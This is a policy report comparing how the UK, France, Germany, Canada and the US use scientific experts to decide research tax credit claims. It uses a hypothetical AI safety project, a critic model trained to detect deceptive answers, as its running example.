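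As of October 2026, HMRC is not known to have published any results from the pilot or changed its terms. Before the launch, it told companies that it might temporarily close the form to new applications to keep response times down, and that it would use applicants' feedback to help decide the future of advance assurance. Advisers have low expectations. Azets' *R&D advance assurance* questions whether enough companies will take part for the results to mean much. BDO expects the service to be of limited use to many businesses, but thinks it could help cautious or inexperienced companies and those with borderline issues. Neither firm is disinterested, since both earn fees from preparing claims and BDO recommends its own method as an alternative to the free government service.

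### A large developer and a small safety company

The established developers of the most advanced AI models are far above the size limits, though a few well-funded start-ups might pass, because a company with 300 staff and little revenue can still meet the test. The established developers would have to rely on their regular contact with HMRC. According to HMRC's manual, its officers often discuss projects with large groups at an early stage, but the manual does not mention a formal ruling at the end of those talks.

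Since 1 July 2026, a company that plans to spend at least £1 billion on a UK project has also been able to get a binding clearance on how the tax rules apply, under HMRC's *Advance Tax Certainty Service*. HMRC aims to issue the clearance within 90 days. It lasts up to five years, according to DWF's *HMRC's new Advance Tax Certainty Service* (2026). A developer building a cluster of data centres might qualify, but the critic project, at $40 million, would fall far below the threshold.

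Even a much bigger research programme could have trouble getting clearance. In its *Draft guidance for the advance tax certainty service* (2025), HMRC excluded ongoing, ordinary business activity, and training and testing models is ordinary business for an AI developer. HMRC also said it would not generally give clearances on matters of fact, though it would consider them case by case. Whether engineers already knew how to build a reliable critic is largely a matter of fact.

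A small safety company could get more help. Suppose a company with 15 employees plans a cheaper version of the critic, and a large developer is paying for part of the work. The company could use one application to ask whether the project is research and the other to ask whether it can claim for the contracted part. The second answer may matter as much as the first, because the right to claim could belong to the customer even if the research is excellent. If this were the company's first claim and its turnover were below £2 million, it could instead choose the older service and have three years of claims covered, but it could not use both services for the same project or period.

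It would still not learn how much of its spending qualifies, because none of the pilot's four questions covers where the research ends. The approved description may also stop fitting the work if the first method fails and the team tries another. In its consultation, HMRC gave this as a reason assurance before research starts can offer only limited certainty, and the problem is worst for the most uncertain projects.

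The company also could not find out whether HMRC thinks the work serves safety, because UK relief has no such test. If Parliament created a safety credit and HMRC ran the pilot's procedure for it, an officer would have 40 days to decide whether the critic makes models more honest or only more accurate, using an online form and the opinion of the applicant's own expert. Few companies do this research, so HMRC could probably examine every application in advance, which it ruled out for research relief in general. It would still need scientists to judge the answers.

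## How do France and Germany bring scientific experts into the decision?

In France, a company can ask scientists to judge its project before it claims the research credit, and a favourable answer binds the tax authority. In Germany, a company cannot get the research allowance, the German equivalent of the credit, until a separate body has certified the project. Both countries can therefore have a technical reviewer from outside the tax authority examine the file, which HMRC's pilot does not guarantee.

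The French credit pays 30 percent of a company's first €100 million of research spending each year and 5 percent of anything above that. For 2023, 29,720 companies declared €27 billion of spending and earned €7.8 billion in credit, according to *Le CIR en 2023* (2025) by the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, the research ministry. These totals include some spending on innovation and clothing collections. If the critic project cost €40 million in France and its developer did little other research there, the credit would be €12 million. Most companies just file a claim, as they do in the UK. The advance ruling, or rescrit, is optional, free and open to companies of any size.

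### How a company asks

Under Article L. 80 B of the French tax procedures code, a company can write to either the tax authority or the research ministry's regional delegate to ask whether its project qualifies for the research tax credit. The tax authority may consult the ministry about the science. The delegate has scientists examine the project and sends the answer to both the company and the tax authority. The ministry warns in its *Guide du crédit d'impôt recherche* (2025) that sending the same request to both voids the procedure, so a company cannot collect two answers and choose the more favourable one.

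A company must file a separate request for each research project, using the ministry's form, the *Modèle de demande de rescrit « Crédit Impôt Recherche »* (2025). It must file at least six months before the deadline for the first credit return that includes the project. A company whose accounts close in December files that return by 15 May. To cover work done in 2026, the critic's developer would have to ask by 15 November 2026, and the answer would be due by mid-February 2027, three months before the return is due.

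On the form, the company identifies the scientific or technical obstacle, a problem that accessible knowledge does not solve. It also describes its method, the results it expects, and each team member's tasks and equipment. The ministry asks for a scientific description and warns against a commercial one. The critic's developer would have to explain why existing methods could not reliably catch deceptive answers, and how its experiments would distinguish a critic that detects lies from one that flags everything.

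French officials describe the timing of a request slightly differently. In *Le rescrit crédit d'impôt recherche*, an information sheet on impots.gouv.fr, the tax authority says a company should ask before the research starts. It will still consider a request made after spending has begun, but the company then loses the benefit of the three-month deadline. The ministry mentions only the six-month rule, but a cautious developer would ask before the first training run.

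French technical agencies once had a larger role. A company could take its request straight to the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which funds research, or to Oséo, a public innovation agency that later became part of Bpifrance. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, recommended in 2013 that Oséo serve only as an entry point for requests. From 2021, Parliament stopped the tax authority from consulting the ANR on new requests because the agency had handled so few. The tax authority's information sheet still lists the ANR as a body companies can approach directly, while the ministry's 2025 guide lists only the regional delegates. An AI safety institute could likewise lose a certifying role if only a handful of developers used it each year.

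### Who reads the file

The research ministry's national list has more than 900 scientific experts, most of them academics, according to the Assemblée nationale's opinion on the 2025 budget. They work, or used to work, at universities, teaching hospitals and public research bodies such as Inria, the national institute for computer science. The ministry recruits, trains and pays them. They look at the reasoning and the experiments as well as the aims and results, so good sales would not help the critic's developer.

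An expert who works on audits promises not to hold a conflicting position in a private company, such as employee, director or partner, and not to do paid consulting on the credit for others. The expert must also observe tax secrecy. *Garantie contre les changements de position de l'administration fiscale* (2015), guidance that the tax authority published in its official bulletin and has since replaced, applied the same secrecy to advance rulings, with criminal penalties for a breach. During an audit, the company may not contact the expert directly, but the ministry can arrange a meeting.

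The ministry told parliament that it has trouble finding experts who know a subject well enough and are independent enough of the company. This would probably be harder in scalable oversight than in most fields, because the people who understand the critic best are likely to have worked for a developer or to want to. The promise the ministry describes also leaves out research grants and free access to a developer's models, which could matter more to an academic than a consulting fee.

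The expert's power depends on where the company sent its request. When the tax authority consults the ministry, the expert advises and a tax official decides. In the 2016 edition of *Garantie contre les changements de position de l'administration fiscale*, the tax authority recommended that its officials always send the company the expert's report, even when they had not followed it. When the company goes directly to the ministry, a favourable answer from the ministry binds the tax authority, as long as the ministry has notified it. A machine-learning researcher's judgment could then commit the treasury to €12 million without any tax official agreeing that the critic is research.

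This power covers only the scientific character of the project. The company can include a question about a tax rule in the same request, which a tax office answers, and it receives both answers together. If it disagrees with one of them, it asks for a new examination by the body that gave that answer, since the tax authority's review panel cannot rule on the science. A safety credit could divide the decision in the same way. Research experts would decide whether the critic was uncertain enough to count as research, and a different body would decide whether it served safety, so the developer would at least know which test it had failed.

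### When nobody answers

If a company gets no answer within three months, its request is approved. This tacit approval binds the tax authority in a later audit, as written approval would. The government confirmed this in its reply to Rauch (2019), in *Délais de remboursement par l'administration fiscale du crédit d'impôt recherche*. HMRC's pilot has a 40-day target, but a company doesn't get approval if HMRC misses it.

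The three-month period starts only when the office has a complete file. If officials ask for missing information, the period stops and a new one begins when they receive it. For example, if the critic's developer applies on 15 November, an official asks for baseline results in mid-January and the company supplies them on 31 January, the new deadline is the end of April, about two weeks before the return is due. An office short of experts could use such requests to delay its decision, though there is no published evidence that French officials do.

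Missing the deadline always favours the company, so an overloaded office would make false approvals, at public expense, rather than false refusals. Difficult files also take longer to judge, so the projects most likely to be approved by default are the ones that most needed an expert. Certainty is worth that risk for a modest claim, but for the critic it would mean that €12 million depended on whether the ministry could find the right specialist by February. France does not appear to publish how many approvals are tacit, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

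A government could treat silence as a refusal, but then an honest company would be refused because the state had too few reviewers. Because there are so few safety claimants, the government could more easily keep tacit approval for small claims and give itself longer to answer large ones.

### What a favourable answer protects

After a favourable answer, the tax authority cannot reclaim the credit just because it has changed its mind about the science. In a 2011 parliamentary question, *crédit d'impôt recherche*, Gorges complained that an opinion from the ministry or an agency was not a real ruling because it did not settle the costs. The government replied in 2012 that the opinion did bind the tax authority on the project, but that officials could not approve amounts in advance because companies did not yet know what they would spend.

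Since September 2015, the smallest companies have also been able to ask the tax authority to accept a minimum amount of qualifying spending for the current year, given how far the research has progressed. The annual turnover limit is €450,000 for most service companies and €1.5 million for companies that mainly sell goods. A young AI safety company with a few small contracts might qualify. It could then get a partial answer on how much of its spending counts, which British applicants will not get from HMRC's pilot.

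The ruling protects the company only if the company described the project precisely, completely and sincerely, and then does the work it described. The tax authority can still check the company's costs. If a developer won approval for a critic designed to catch deceptive answers but spent most of the money making its chatbot more accurate, it could not rely on the ruling for that spending.

Research plans also change for good reasons. *Mise en place du rescrit CIR « roulant »* (2016), published in the tax authority's official bulletin, BOFiP, introduced a revisable ruling for projects that last several years. A company with a favourable ruling describes what has changed and asks officials to update their decision. As before, the company must apply at least six months before its tax return is due, and officials must answer within three months. Only companies whose first ruling came from the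 tax authority can use this procedure, so a developer that went straight to the scientists at the ministry cannot.

The dates suit slow research better than AI research. If the critic's team found in June that its training method did not work, it could ask for a revision by 15 November, but a discovery in December would come too late for tacit approval for that year. The authority could still answer, but under its 2016 guidance only an explicit answer would bind it.

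### After a refusal

A refused company has two months to ask for a second examination. A panel must then consider the case within three months, and the company can speak to the panel if it asked to in its request. When the science is in dispute, a new expert reads the same file. A company with new evidence can instead make a fresh request, and if that fails, it can ask for a second examination of the new decision. HMRC's pilot allows neither an appeal nor a second application.

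This helps a company whose first reviewer misunderstood its work. It also makes approval more likely for any claim on which competent experts disagree. Suppose each expert has an even chance of accepting the critic as research, the two judge independently and the panel follows the second one. The developer's chance of approval rises from 50 to 75 percent:

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Real experts share training and guidelines, so their opinions would be less independent than this and the gain would be smaller. Only the company can ask for the second reading, and it will do so only after a refusal, so no second expert looks at a project that the first wrongly approved. For very large borderline claims, a government could correct this by having two experts read every file from the start.

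A company may also claim the credit despite the French refusal, but it then risks having to repay the money after an audit.

### Few companies ask

The government said in reply to Gorges that French offices handled 72 requests in 2007 and 268 in 2010, after it had made the procedure easier to use. In a July 2021 report, the Assemblée nationale still described the rescrit as little used. It gave the number of requests that reached the tax authority:

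| Year | Research projects | Research projects with a minimum amount | Innovation projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 245 | 21 | 113 | 379 |
| 2018 | 231 | 19 | 87 | 337 |
| 2019 | 231 | 11 | 86 | 328 |
| 2020 | 258 | 10 | 95 | 363 |

The same report put the number of companies claiming the credit at 26,130, which gives about 1.4 requests for every 100 claimants in 2020. The share of companies that made a request could be lower, because some will have sent several, or higher, because the tax authority had no count of requests sent directly to the ministry. France does not appear to publish an approval rate either, so official figures can't be used to tell whether its scientists are more generous than HMRC's officers.

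Officials disagreed about why so few companies ask. The tax policy department suggested companies might have no particular difficulty with their claims. The Inspection générale des finances, the finance ministry's inspectorate, thought companies might fear attracting an audit and might not know what to ask so early in a project. British advisers also reported a fear of audits to HMRC. If that fear deters companies even where independent scientists judge the claims, adding experts to a voluntary service will probably not bring in many borderline claims, because the companies making them have the most to lose by asking.

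The paperwork may also deter some companies, although they need much of it anyway. Michelin told the deputies that writing and following up its project descriptions for the credit took 1,000 working days, worth about 3 percent of the credit it received.

### The same experts in a later audit

The tax authority normally has three years after filing to check a claim. An auditor who doubts the science can ask the research ministry for an expert. The law also lets the ministry start its own check, but officials told parliament that in practice it waits for the tax authority to ask.

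The company has 30 days to send its technical file and can ask for 30 more. The ministry can then request further information twice, and the company has 30 days to answer each time. The company must normally write the technical documents in French, so an international developer would need to do some translation. The expert judges only whether the work meets the research criteria and will not suggest that it might qualify for France's separate innovation credit instead. The ministry sends its opinion to the company and the tax authority. The tax authority alone decides whether to demand more tax, and it does not have to follow the opinion.

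If the company disagrees, it can ask to send the case to an advisory committee before the audit ends. A senior administrative judge chairs the committee, which also includes an official from the tax authority and usually one from the research ministry. A scientist who has not worked on the case may join them. The tax authority usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to. If the tax authority refuses a refund without fully auditing the company's accounts, the company cannot use the committee, but it can still go to a mediator or to court.

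These experts see a small and shrinking part of the audits. The tax authority referred about 750 files to the ministry in 2017 and about 400 in 2023. In 2021 the ministry said it saw between a quarter and a third of the files, but it now estimates that 80 to 90 percent of audits of the credit go ahead without it. It attributed the fall to tax offices referring fewer cases and to each case covering more years, projects and disciplines, which leaves the experts less time. In 2023, the ministry's experts took part in only 114 of the 632 full audits that ended with a correction to the credit.

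So a French company that does not ask for a ruling may well face a tax official with no scientific adviser, as it would in the UK. For the scientific side of some audits, the tax authority relies on a unit specialising in computerised accounts. Its staff may know a lot about software without being able to tell whether an experiment in scalable oversight could have failed.

French audits also don't reliably measure how many claims are wrong, because the tax authority audits companies it suspects and has no random checks like HMRC's. It corrects about 1,000 credits a year, for a total of roughly €200 million. The correction rate is 26 percent for large companies and 6.3 percent for smaller ones, mainly because auditors visit large companies very regularly. The tax authority's computer system does not record how many audits included the credit, or whether a correction removed all or only part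 of it.

Companies have complained most about how they are heard. A tax auditor must give the company a chance to argue its case, but the ministry's expert has no such duty and can work from the file alone. *Amendement n° CF102* (Tardy, 2015) called the procedure too detached from the business and proposed a compulsory interview after each check, but it never came to a vote. In practice, the ministry often arranges a meeting before it rejects spending. Companies also told the deputies in 2021 that the tax auditor and the expert sometimes duplicated or contradicted each other, particularly when the auditor started alone and the expert gave an opinion later.

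Another complaint is that the ministry revises its guide every year and its experts apply the newest edition, even to work that a company documented under an older one. The 2021 report warned that this could create legal uncertainty. The problem would be worse for a safety credit, because its definitions could change a good deal in three years. An expert judging the critic in 2029 should use the definition that applied when the team did the work.

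### Germany's compulsory certificate

Germany introduced its research allowance in 2020 under the Research Allowance Act (Forschungszulagengesetz). A company first applies to the Bescheinigungsstelle Forschungszulage (BSFZ), the certification body for the allowance, which decides whether to certify the project as research or development under the act. The company then applies to its tax office for the allowance, which the office cannot grant without the certificate. Applying to the BSFZ is free, whereas claimants in Spain pay private certifiers.

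The BSFZ accepts basic research, industrial research and experimental development, and companies can apply online at any time before, during or after a project, provided that the work began after 1 January 2020, according to its leaflet *Steuerliche Forschungsförderung für Unternehmen* (2026). The critic's developer could therefore wait until it had its results and then show the BSFZ what each experiment had tested, but it would have spent the money before knowing whether the project qualified.

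Germany seems to ask for less novelty than France or the UK. In *Die Forschungszulage in der Praxis* (2026), the chemical industry association VCI tells its members that work only has to be new and uncertain within the company, and that failed and abandoned projects can qualify. VCI wants its members to apply, so it may be describing the rule generously. If VCI is right, a small company that built its first critic by adapting a published method might get a certificate in Germany, while an expert in France could object that the answer was already in the literature. The definition of novelty could then affect borderline claims as much as who judges them.

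IHK, the German chamber of industry and commerce, calls the certificate a basic decision for the tax administration, meaning that the tax office builds its own decision on it. The BSFZ tells companies that a certified project gives them a legal right to the allowance, with no competition from other applicants and no budget that might run out. The tax office still decides how much spending belongs to the project and whether the law covers that kind of spending.

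The two bodies can disagree at that boundary. VCI reports that the BSFZ's practice conflicts with the finance ministry's instructions on contracts in which a company pays someone else to produce a particular item, such as a housing for a device. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it paid a contractor to write thousands of deceptive answers for the critic to find. The BSFZ might regard the answers as part of the experiment, while the tax office might regard them as an ordinary purchase.

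Companies can also face delays after they receive the certificate. In December 2025, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen replied in *Umsetzung der steuerlichen Forschungszulage durch die Berliner Finanzverwaltung* (2025) to a member of Berlin's parliament who had passed on companies' complaints about delays at the city's tax offices well after the scientific step. A position paper, *Forschungszulage optimieren* (2025), calls for officials to reuse information that companies have already entered. A government that splits the decision between two bodies should expect similar complaints unless both can work from the same file.

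About 19,000 companies had applied by the middle of 2025, which shows that a technical body can handle a general research scheme on a national scale. The number doesn't show how many projects the BSFZ refused, or whether it was right to refuse them. Germany has raised the amount companies can receive several times. *Drei Jahre Forschungszulage* (2023), published by Stifterverband, an association that promotes research, gave the maximum as €1 million per company per year. The allowance now covers 25 percent of up to €12 million of spending for a large company and 35 percent for a small or medium-sized one. The critic's developer could therefore receive at most €3 million for the year, a quarter of what the French credit might pay. ZEW (2025), an economic research institute, estimates how much the scheme could pay out if every eligible company applied, but it assumes that the BSFZ and the tax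 offices accept all the spending.

### An opinion or a permit

A French company with a weak claim can file it without first showing the project to a scientist, whereas in Germany the same company must apply to the BSFZ for a certificate or forgo the tax benefit. This difference affects how much a doubtful claim is worth. The critic's claim, which had a 50% chance of passing a check, was worth $8.7 million on average when the tax authority examined one claim in five. It would be worth $5 million if every claimant needed a certificate and a refusal carried no penalty.

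Refusals matter more in Germany for the same reason. A French company that thinks the expert is wrong can still claim the credit and defend its work later, but a German company that is wrongly refused a certificate loses the allowance unless it can get the decision changed. A compulsory certifier therefore needs a good way to correct its mistakes, and the French second examination, with a new expert, would be more valuable in Germany than in France.

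Compulsory certification also requires far more reviewers, since they must read the obvious cases along with the doubtful ones. France's 900 part-time experts could not easily read a project file from each of nearly 30,000 claimants every year. A safety credit would require far fewer reviewers, although each file might need a specialist who is harder to find.

The certificate also leaves a record. *Neue Datenbasis zur Evaluierung der FuE-Förderung von Unternehmen in Deutschland* (Stifterverband, 2026) describes how researchers are linking the BSFZ's application data to long-running surveys of company research to study what the allowance achieves. France has few comparable records of projects that no expert has examined. For a safety credit, such data could show whether certified projects later produced methods that other developers used, and which types of claim reviewers found hardest to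 judge.

Neither country's experts have to decide whether research makes anything safer. They also find it easier to judge a whole project than to separate its parts. For the critic, a certificate that only approved the project would leave the tax office to work out how much of the €40 million paid for experiments and how much for repeating a method that already worked. A technical body would have to name the training runs it accepted. Otherwise, the hardest scientific question in the claim would go back to an official with an accounting background.

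## How do Canada's technical reviewers decide whether work is research?

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), Canada's tax authority, employs scientists and engineers, called research and technology advisors, to judge research claims. When the CRA reviews both the work and the costs in a claim, an advisor decides whether the work is research and a financial reviewer checks the spending. The two have different managers but share the file. The company therefore deals with one agency, unlike in Germany, and the CRA's reviewers don't have to ask another ministry for a scientist, as French auditors do.

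The advisors work on the Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) scheme, the federal government's largest research support programme. The CRA allowed C$4.6 billion in credits in the year to March 2026, according to its annual statistics, *Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) tax incentives*. Software accounted for 42.6 percent of that, up from 35.7 percent four years earlier, so advisors already assess a lot of software work. A small Canadian company can receive a refundable credit of 35 percent on up to C$6 million of spending, for a maximum of C$2.1 million, according to Mondaq's *Canada Just Made SR&ED More Valuable And Easier To Access*.

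### The test

Canada's Income Tax Act defines research as a systematic investigation in science or technology, by experiment or analysis, that aims to advance scientific knowledge or achieve a technological advance. In its *Guidelines on the eligibility of work for scientific research and experimental development* (2021), the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) divides this definition into a "why", the advance the work aims for, and a "how", the systematic investigation.

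To meet the "why" requirement, a company must have lacked knowledge it needed. The CRA counts whatever the company's own people knew, or could reasonably have found in public sources, as knowledge the company already had. If that knowledge left them unsure whether they could reach their objective, the company faced a scientific or technological uncertainty, and the research began when they recognised it. An attempt to resolve the uncertainty counts even if it fails, but avoiding the problem with a known method does not. The company must also be looking for conceptual knowledge, such as a theory or a model that predicts results, not just data.

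To meet the "how" requirement, the company has to form a hypothesis, test it, draw logical conclusions and keep the evidence that the work produces. Many well-run engineering projects fail this requirement because they follow established procedures from start to finish.

The law also excludes some work, including quality control, routine data collection, commercial production, and research in the social sciences or humanities. Programming, data collection, testing and psychological research can count if they directly support an eligible project and are in proportion to its needs.

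According to the CRA's *A brief history of the guidance on the eligibility of work*, the finance department agreed in 1986 that research needs some advance, some uncertainty and a systematic approach. When the CRA rewrote its guidance in 2021, Torys (2022), a law firm, reported confusion over whether the law had changed or only how the CRA would administer it. The CRA says the legal definition is the same. Its predecessor, Revenue Canada, had already concluded that strictly factual tests could not settle whether work was eligible, and that the decision would need the opinion of experts in the area.

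In its budget of 5 November 2026, the government proposed spending C$930 million over five years to extend the research tax credit to some commercialisation costs, such as obtaining regulatory approvals and certifications (Legal 500, *What Emerging Technology Companies, Founders And Investors Need To Know About The 2026 Federal Budget*, 2026). An AI developer that does no experiments might then be able to claim the cost of getting a model certified, depending on the guidance the CRA is to publish for each sector.

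### How an advisor might judge the critic

Suppose the critic's developer had done its work in Canada and the CRA assigned an advisor to the claim. The advisor would ask what the team could have learned without experiments. If published papers already explained how to train a critic to catch deceptive answers from a similar model, the team could have read them instead. The developer might reply that the critics in those papers checked short answers, while its own had to check long computer programs. The CRA accepts that using existing technology in a new setting can require new knowledge, so the advisor would have to decide whether the team could have predicted the result from the papers.

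The advisor would then look for a hypothesis, something more specific than the aim of building a better critic. One hypothesis might be that a critic trained on lies the team had planted would also recognise kinds of lie it had never seen. The team could test this by holding some kinds back from training, and could mix in honest answers to catch a critic that flags everything. If the developer produced only a table of accuracy scores, the advisor could object that these were just data. The claim would be much stronger if the developer explained which lies the critic misses and why, even if the critic never worked well enough to use.

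The later, larger runs are harder to judge. If the team was repeating a settled method to get a product ready for sale, the advisor would probably refuse them. But the CRA's own example of experimental development is scaling up a process to make a vaccine quickly and in large quantities. The CRA also accepts that trying to meet a cost target can create technological uncertainty. The developer could therefore argue that nobody knew whether the critic would still work at the larger size or could become cheap enough to check every answer. Two careful advisors might well disagree about which runs qualify.

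Whether the smaller costs qualify depends mostly on the purpose of the work. Logging a chatbot's harmful answers every month would be routine, but labelling answers for one of the critic experiments can count as support. A study of whether the model can fool human graders might also count, as psychological research supporting the project. But a study of which values a model ought to follow would probably be excluded as social sciences or humanities research. A safety credit that used the Canadian definition would therefore leave out much of the governance work that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to subsidise.

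### From the first call to the draft finding

The CRA assesses the risk of every claim and chooses some for review on that basis and others at random. A company cannot withdraw a claim once the CRA has chosen it. According to *The SR&ED Review Process* (2025), the CRA's guide for claimants, a reviewer then phones the company, explains which projects have raised questions and arranges a meeting, normally by video. The CRA then sends a letter listing the documents it wants, and generally gives the company 30 days to supply any it needs before the meeting.

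At the meeting, the reviewers interview the people who did or supervised the work. The CRA advises them to explain the project in chronological order, in their own technical terms, and to discuss failures as well as results. The reviewers may ask to tour the premises, which for an AI developer would probably mean a demonstration on a shared screen. They prefer dated records specific to the work, and the CRA mentions software commit logs, which record each change to a program. The critic's developer could add its logs of training runs.

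A company cannot make up for missing records with good answers in an interview. Tax Court judge Bowman wrote in a leading case that it "seems self-evident" that a company should keep a detailed record of its hypotheses, tests and results as it works. *Issues of service and fairness within the Scientific Research and Experimental Development Tax Incentive Program* (2011), from the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsman, quotes this passage when describing companies' complaints about paperwork.

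Before the meeting ends, the reviewers normally give the company their preliminary findings or explain what they still need. If the advisor has misunderstood an experiment, the engineer who ran it can correct the mistake there. The advisor then writes a report on whether each project is eligible, and the financial reviewer uses it to adjust the costs. Because the advisor judged the science, they can explain to the financial reviewer which training runs were experiments.

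If the reviewers propose to reduce the claim, they send the company the report and their calculations. The company generally has 30 days to reply in writing. The reviewers consider only new information or arguments, and must give reasons if they do not change their minds.

The *Claim Review Manual for Research and Technology Advisors* allows the CRA to hire an outside consultant to give an advisor an opinion on a project outside the advisor's field. For the critic, the CRA would probably have as much trouble as the French ministry finding a consultant without ties to developers.

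The CRA aims to take no more than 180 days to process a refundable claim that it reviews. In 2025–26 it met this target for 92.5 percent of the claims it had selected for service or review. It has no such target for non-refundable claims, the kind a large developer would usually file.

### When the company disagrees

A company can take a disagreement to the advisor and then to the advisor's manager. After that, it can ask for an administrative review, in which the CRA checks whether the reviewers followed the law and its own procedures but does not judge the science again. The CRA told the Ombudsman's office that it lacked the resources for a second technical review of every disputed file.

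Once the CRA issues its tax assessment, the company has 90 days to file a formal objection. That limit may change. BLG's *Federal Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the November budget also included revisions to the objection periods.

The CRA's Appeals Branch decides objections. In 2011, the Ombudsman's office found that this branch had nobody qualified to evaluate the science. The Appeals Branch sent scientific questions back to the Compliance Programs Branch, which runs the research credit. A separate group of advisors there, who took no part in original decisions, gave an opinion. The appeals headquarters could hire an external consultant for complex, high-stakes cases. The law firm Counter Tax, in *SR&ED and CRA notices of objection*, reports that the CRA has hired more scientists and engineers for this work and lets them contact the company, although they review the file without visiting.

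If the objection fails, the company can appeal to the Tax Court, the first decision-maker outside the CRA. Few small companies could afford an appeal over one doubtful project.

### Results and consistency

In 2025–26 the CRA processed 23,677 claims. It accepted 90 percent as filed and 6 percent after changes, and denied 4 percent, so roughly 2,400 companies had their claims reduced or denied. These shares have barely changed since 2021–22, while the credits claimed have grown from C$3.4 billion to C$4.9 billion a year.

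The CRA does not include the number of advisors in these statistics, or the number of claims they reviewed. The 90 percent may include both claims that an advisor examined and approved and claims that no advisor saw, so readers cannot calculate how often a review ends in a refusal. They also cannot calculate how many files each advisor handles. The statistics do not include an estimate of wrong claims like the one HMRC produces, though the CRA could probably make one because it picks some claims at random.

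The evidence on consistency is mostly old. BetaKit's *How the CRA is supporting innovation through SR&ED during COVID-19* reported that, among companies the CRA had reviewed, 85 percent in the Prairies kept more than half of their credit, compared with 57 percent in the Ontario Centre region. The gap could mean that some advisors were stricter than others, but the regions also have different industries and perhaps different claim preparers.

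The Ombudsman's office had looked into the same complaint in 2011 and could not establish whether regions applied the rules differently. It noted that two projects may look alike until someone examines the details, and that one company's claim may succeed only because nobody reviewed it. Very few claimants would file a formal complaint, so investigators had little to test. The CRA now assigns files nationally, so an advisor in one province may review a company in another. This should reduce differences between regions, but not between individual advisors.

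The Ombudsman's investigators found clearer evidence on how advisors explained their decisions. They read excerpts from a sample of advisors' reports. Most contained enough reasons, but in some the advisor only asserted the conclusion. One advisor wrote that designing a certain product "is not considered an attempted technological advancement" without explaining why. The CRA acknowledged that it could not defend labels such as "routine engineering" on objection without supporting evidence. A scientist can evidently make the same mistake as HMRC's officer in the Get Onbord case. The CRA had only recently introduced its quality checks when the investigators read these reports, so its advisors may do better now.

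### Approval before the work starts

Since 1 April 2026, the CRA's pre-claim approval has let smaller companies ask an advisor for a decision before they begin a project. Its earlier services offered less. In a 2011 guide, the CRA offered only a preliminary opinion and warned that it could make the final decision only after a company had filed. It ended a later consultation service on 1 January 2026, according to Rotfleisch's *CRA SR&ED Pre-Claim Approval Process (2026)*.

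A company may apply if its gross income is below C$25 million and it is in good standing with the CRA. The project must be new, and its eligibility must not be under objection or before a court. The company can submit up to three projects through its online tax account and attach project plans and other documents, which HMRC's pilot does not allow. According to the CRA's launch notice, *Tax Tip* (2026), a company can complete the application in less than a day and will meet an SR&ED specialist within four weeks if a meeting is needed.

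This meeting lasts two to five hours. First-time claimants must have it, but the CRA may waive it for companies that have claimed before. In *After you apply*, the CRA tells applicants to bring the technical expert who will do the work or understands it. The advisor asks what is already known, what is uncertain, and which hypotheses and experiments the company has planned. The company receives a written decision with reasons within eight weeks of applying, and an approval can last up to three years.

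This could be very useful for the safety company with 15 employees. If its cheaper critic cost C$2 million and the full 35 percent rate applied, the credit would be worth C$700,000. The advisor might notice at the meeting that the company had planned to test the critic only on lies. An auditor who found the same flaw two years later could only refuse the credit, but after the meeting the company could still add honest answers before the first training run, which would improve both the claim and the research.

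Approval covers only the science, so the CRA may still review the claim's costs. If it does, it aims to finish within 90 days instead of the usual 180, but only if every project in the claim has approval, according to its *Infographic* (2026). A company with two clearly eligible projects and one doubtful one therefore has a reason to submit all three, which may bring in borderline work that companies would otherwise not raise with the CRA. This incentive is modest, though, because faster reviews help only a minority of claims. The CRA accepts most claims as filed and processes 95 percent of these within 60 days.

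AI research plans can change completely within three years. The CRA "encourages" a company that makes material changes to contact its advisor. It does not define a material change in its guidance to applicants, say whether the approval lapses, or set a deadline for a revised answer. New settings for the same training method would probably not be a material change. If the team stopped training a critic and instead tried to detect lies from the model's internal activity, it would be testing a different hypothesis, and a cautious company would ask for a new decision in writing.

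A company whose application is refused cannot file a formal objection. It can change the project materially and apply again, or do the work anyway and file an ordinary claim, with the usual right to object if the CRA rejects it. In its instructions to advisors, the CRA calls information from earlier reviews valuable for assessing the risk of new claims, so a company that goes ahead after a refusal should probably expect a review.

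The CRA does not appear to have published any results from the process, which opened on 1 April 2026. Its latest annual statistics end the day before, so it may not publish the number of applications or the approval rate until 2027.

### Scientists on the tax authority's payroll

In Canada, a developer whose claim raises scientific doubts can explain its experiments to a technically trained advisor who has the power to accept them, which solves the problem that companies complain about most in the UK. But advisors cover fields from food processing to medicine, and a good software engineer may know little about scalable oversight. The CRA would need only a few people with that knowledge for a safety credit, but it would have to compete with AI developers to hire them.

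The advisors' impartiality is harder to judge. Some claimants told the Ombudsman's office that the Compliance Programs Branch had an enforcement culture and was too tight-fisted to run an incentive. The office had no mandate to decide which part of government should run the scheme. The CRA's high acceptance rate does not suggest general hostility to claimants, but it is weak evidence of how advisors treat difficult cases.

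There is also pressure to approve claims. The government presents the credit as support for business. When the CRA was planning pre-claim approval, it said it would consult about 20 claimants and industry associations on the design. These groups have good reason to want quick approvals, and no one in the consultation had the job of arguing for refusals.

As in France, only refused companies ask for another opinion, so objections do not reveal projects that were wrongly approved. The CRA could send large disputed refusals and a random sample of approved projects to outside scientists. The branch that made a decision would then no longer be the only source of scientific opinion on whether it was right.

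Canada's scheme has no safety test either. An advisor who has checked whether the critic can recognise unfamiliar lies without flagging honest answers already knows a good deal about whether it reduces deception. To decide whether reducing deception makes a powerful model safer, the advisor would also need to know how such models fail, and the CRA has had no reason to hire for that knowledge.

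## How does the US Department of Energy help decide who receives a tax credit?

The Department of Energy ranks projects that apply for the Section 48C credit, a US tax credit for energy manufacturing. The IRS then awards credits from the top of the list until it reaches the cap set by Congress, so a planned factory can meet every condition and still receive nothing. Technical reviewers have to do more here than for a German certificate or a Canadian advisor's report, because they compare projects as well as judge each one.

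Congress created the credit in 2009 with $2.3 billion and added $10 billion in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Eligible projects are factories that make or recycle clean energy equipment, plants that process critical materials, and retrofits that cut an industrial site's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 percent. Under the 2022 law, the credit is 30 percent of the qualifying investment if the company pays construction workers the local going rate and uses enough apprentices, and generally 6 percent if it doesn't. Congress also reserved $4 billion for places where a coal mine or coal-fired power unit had closed, and for neighbouring areas.

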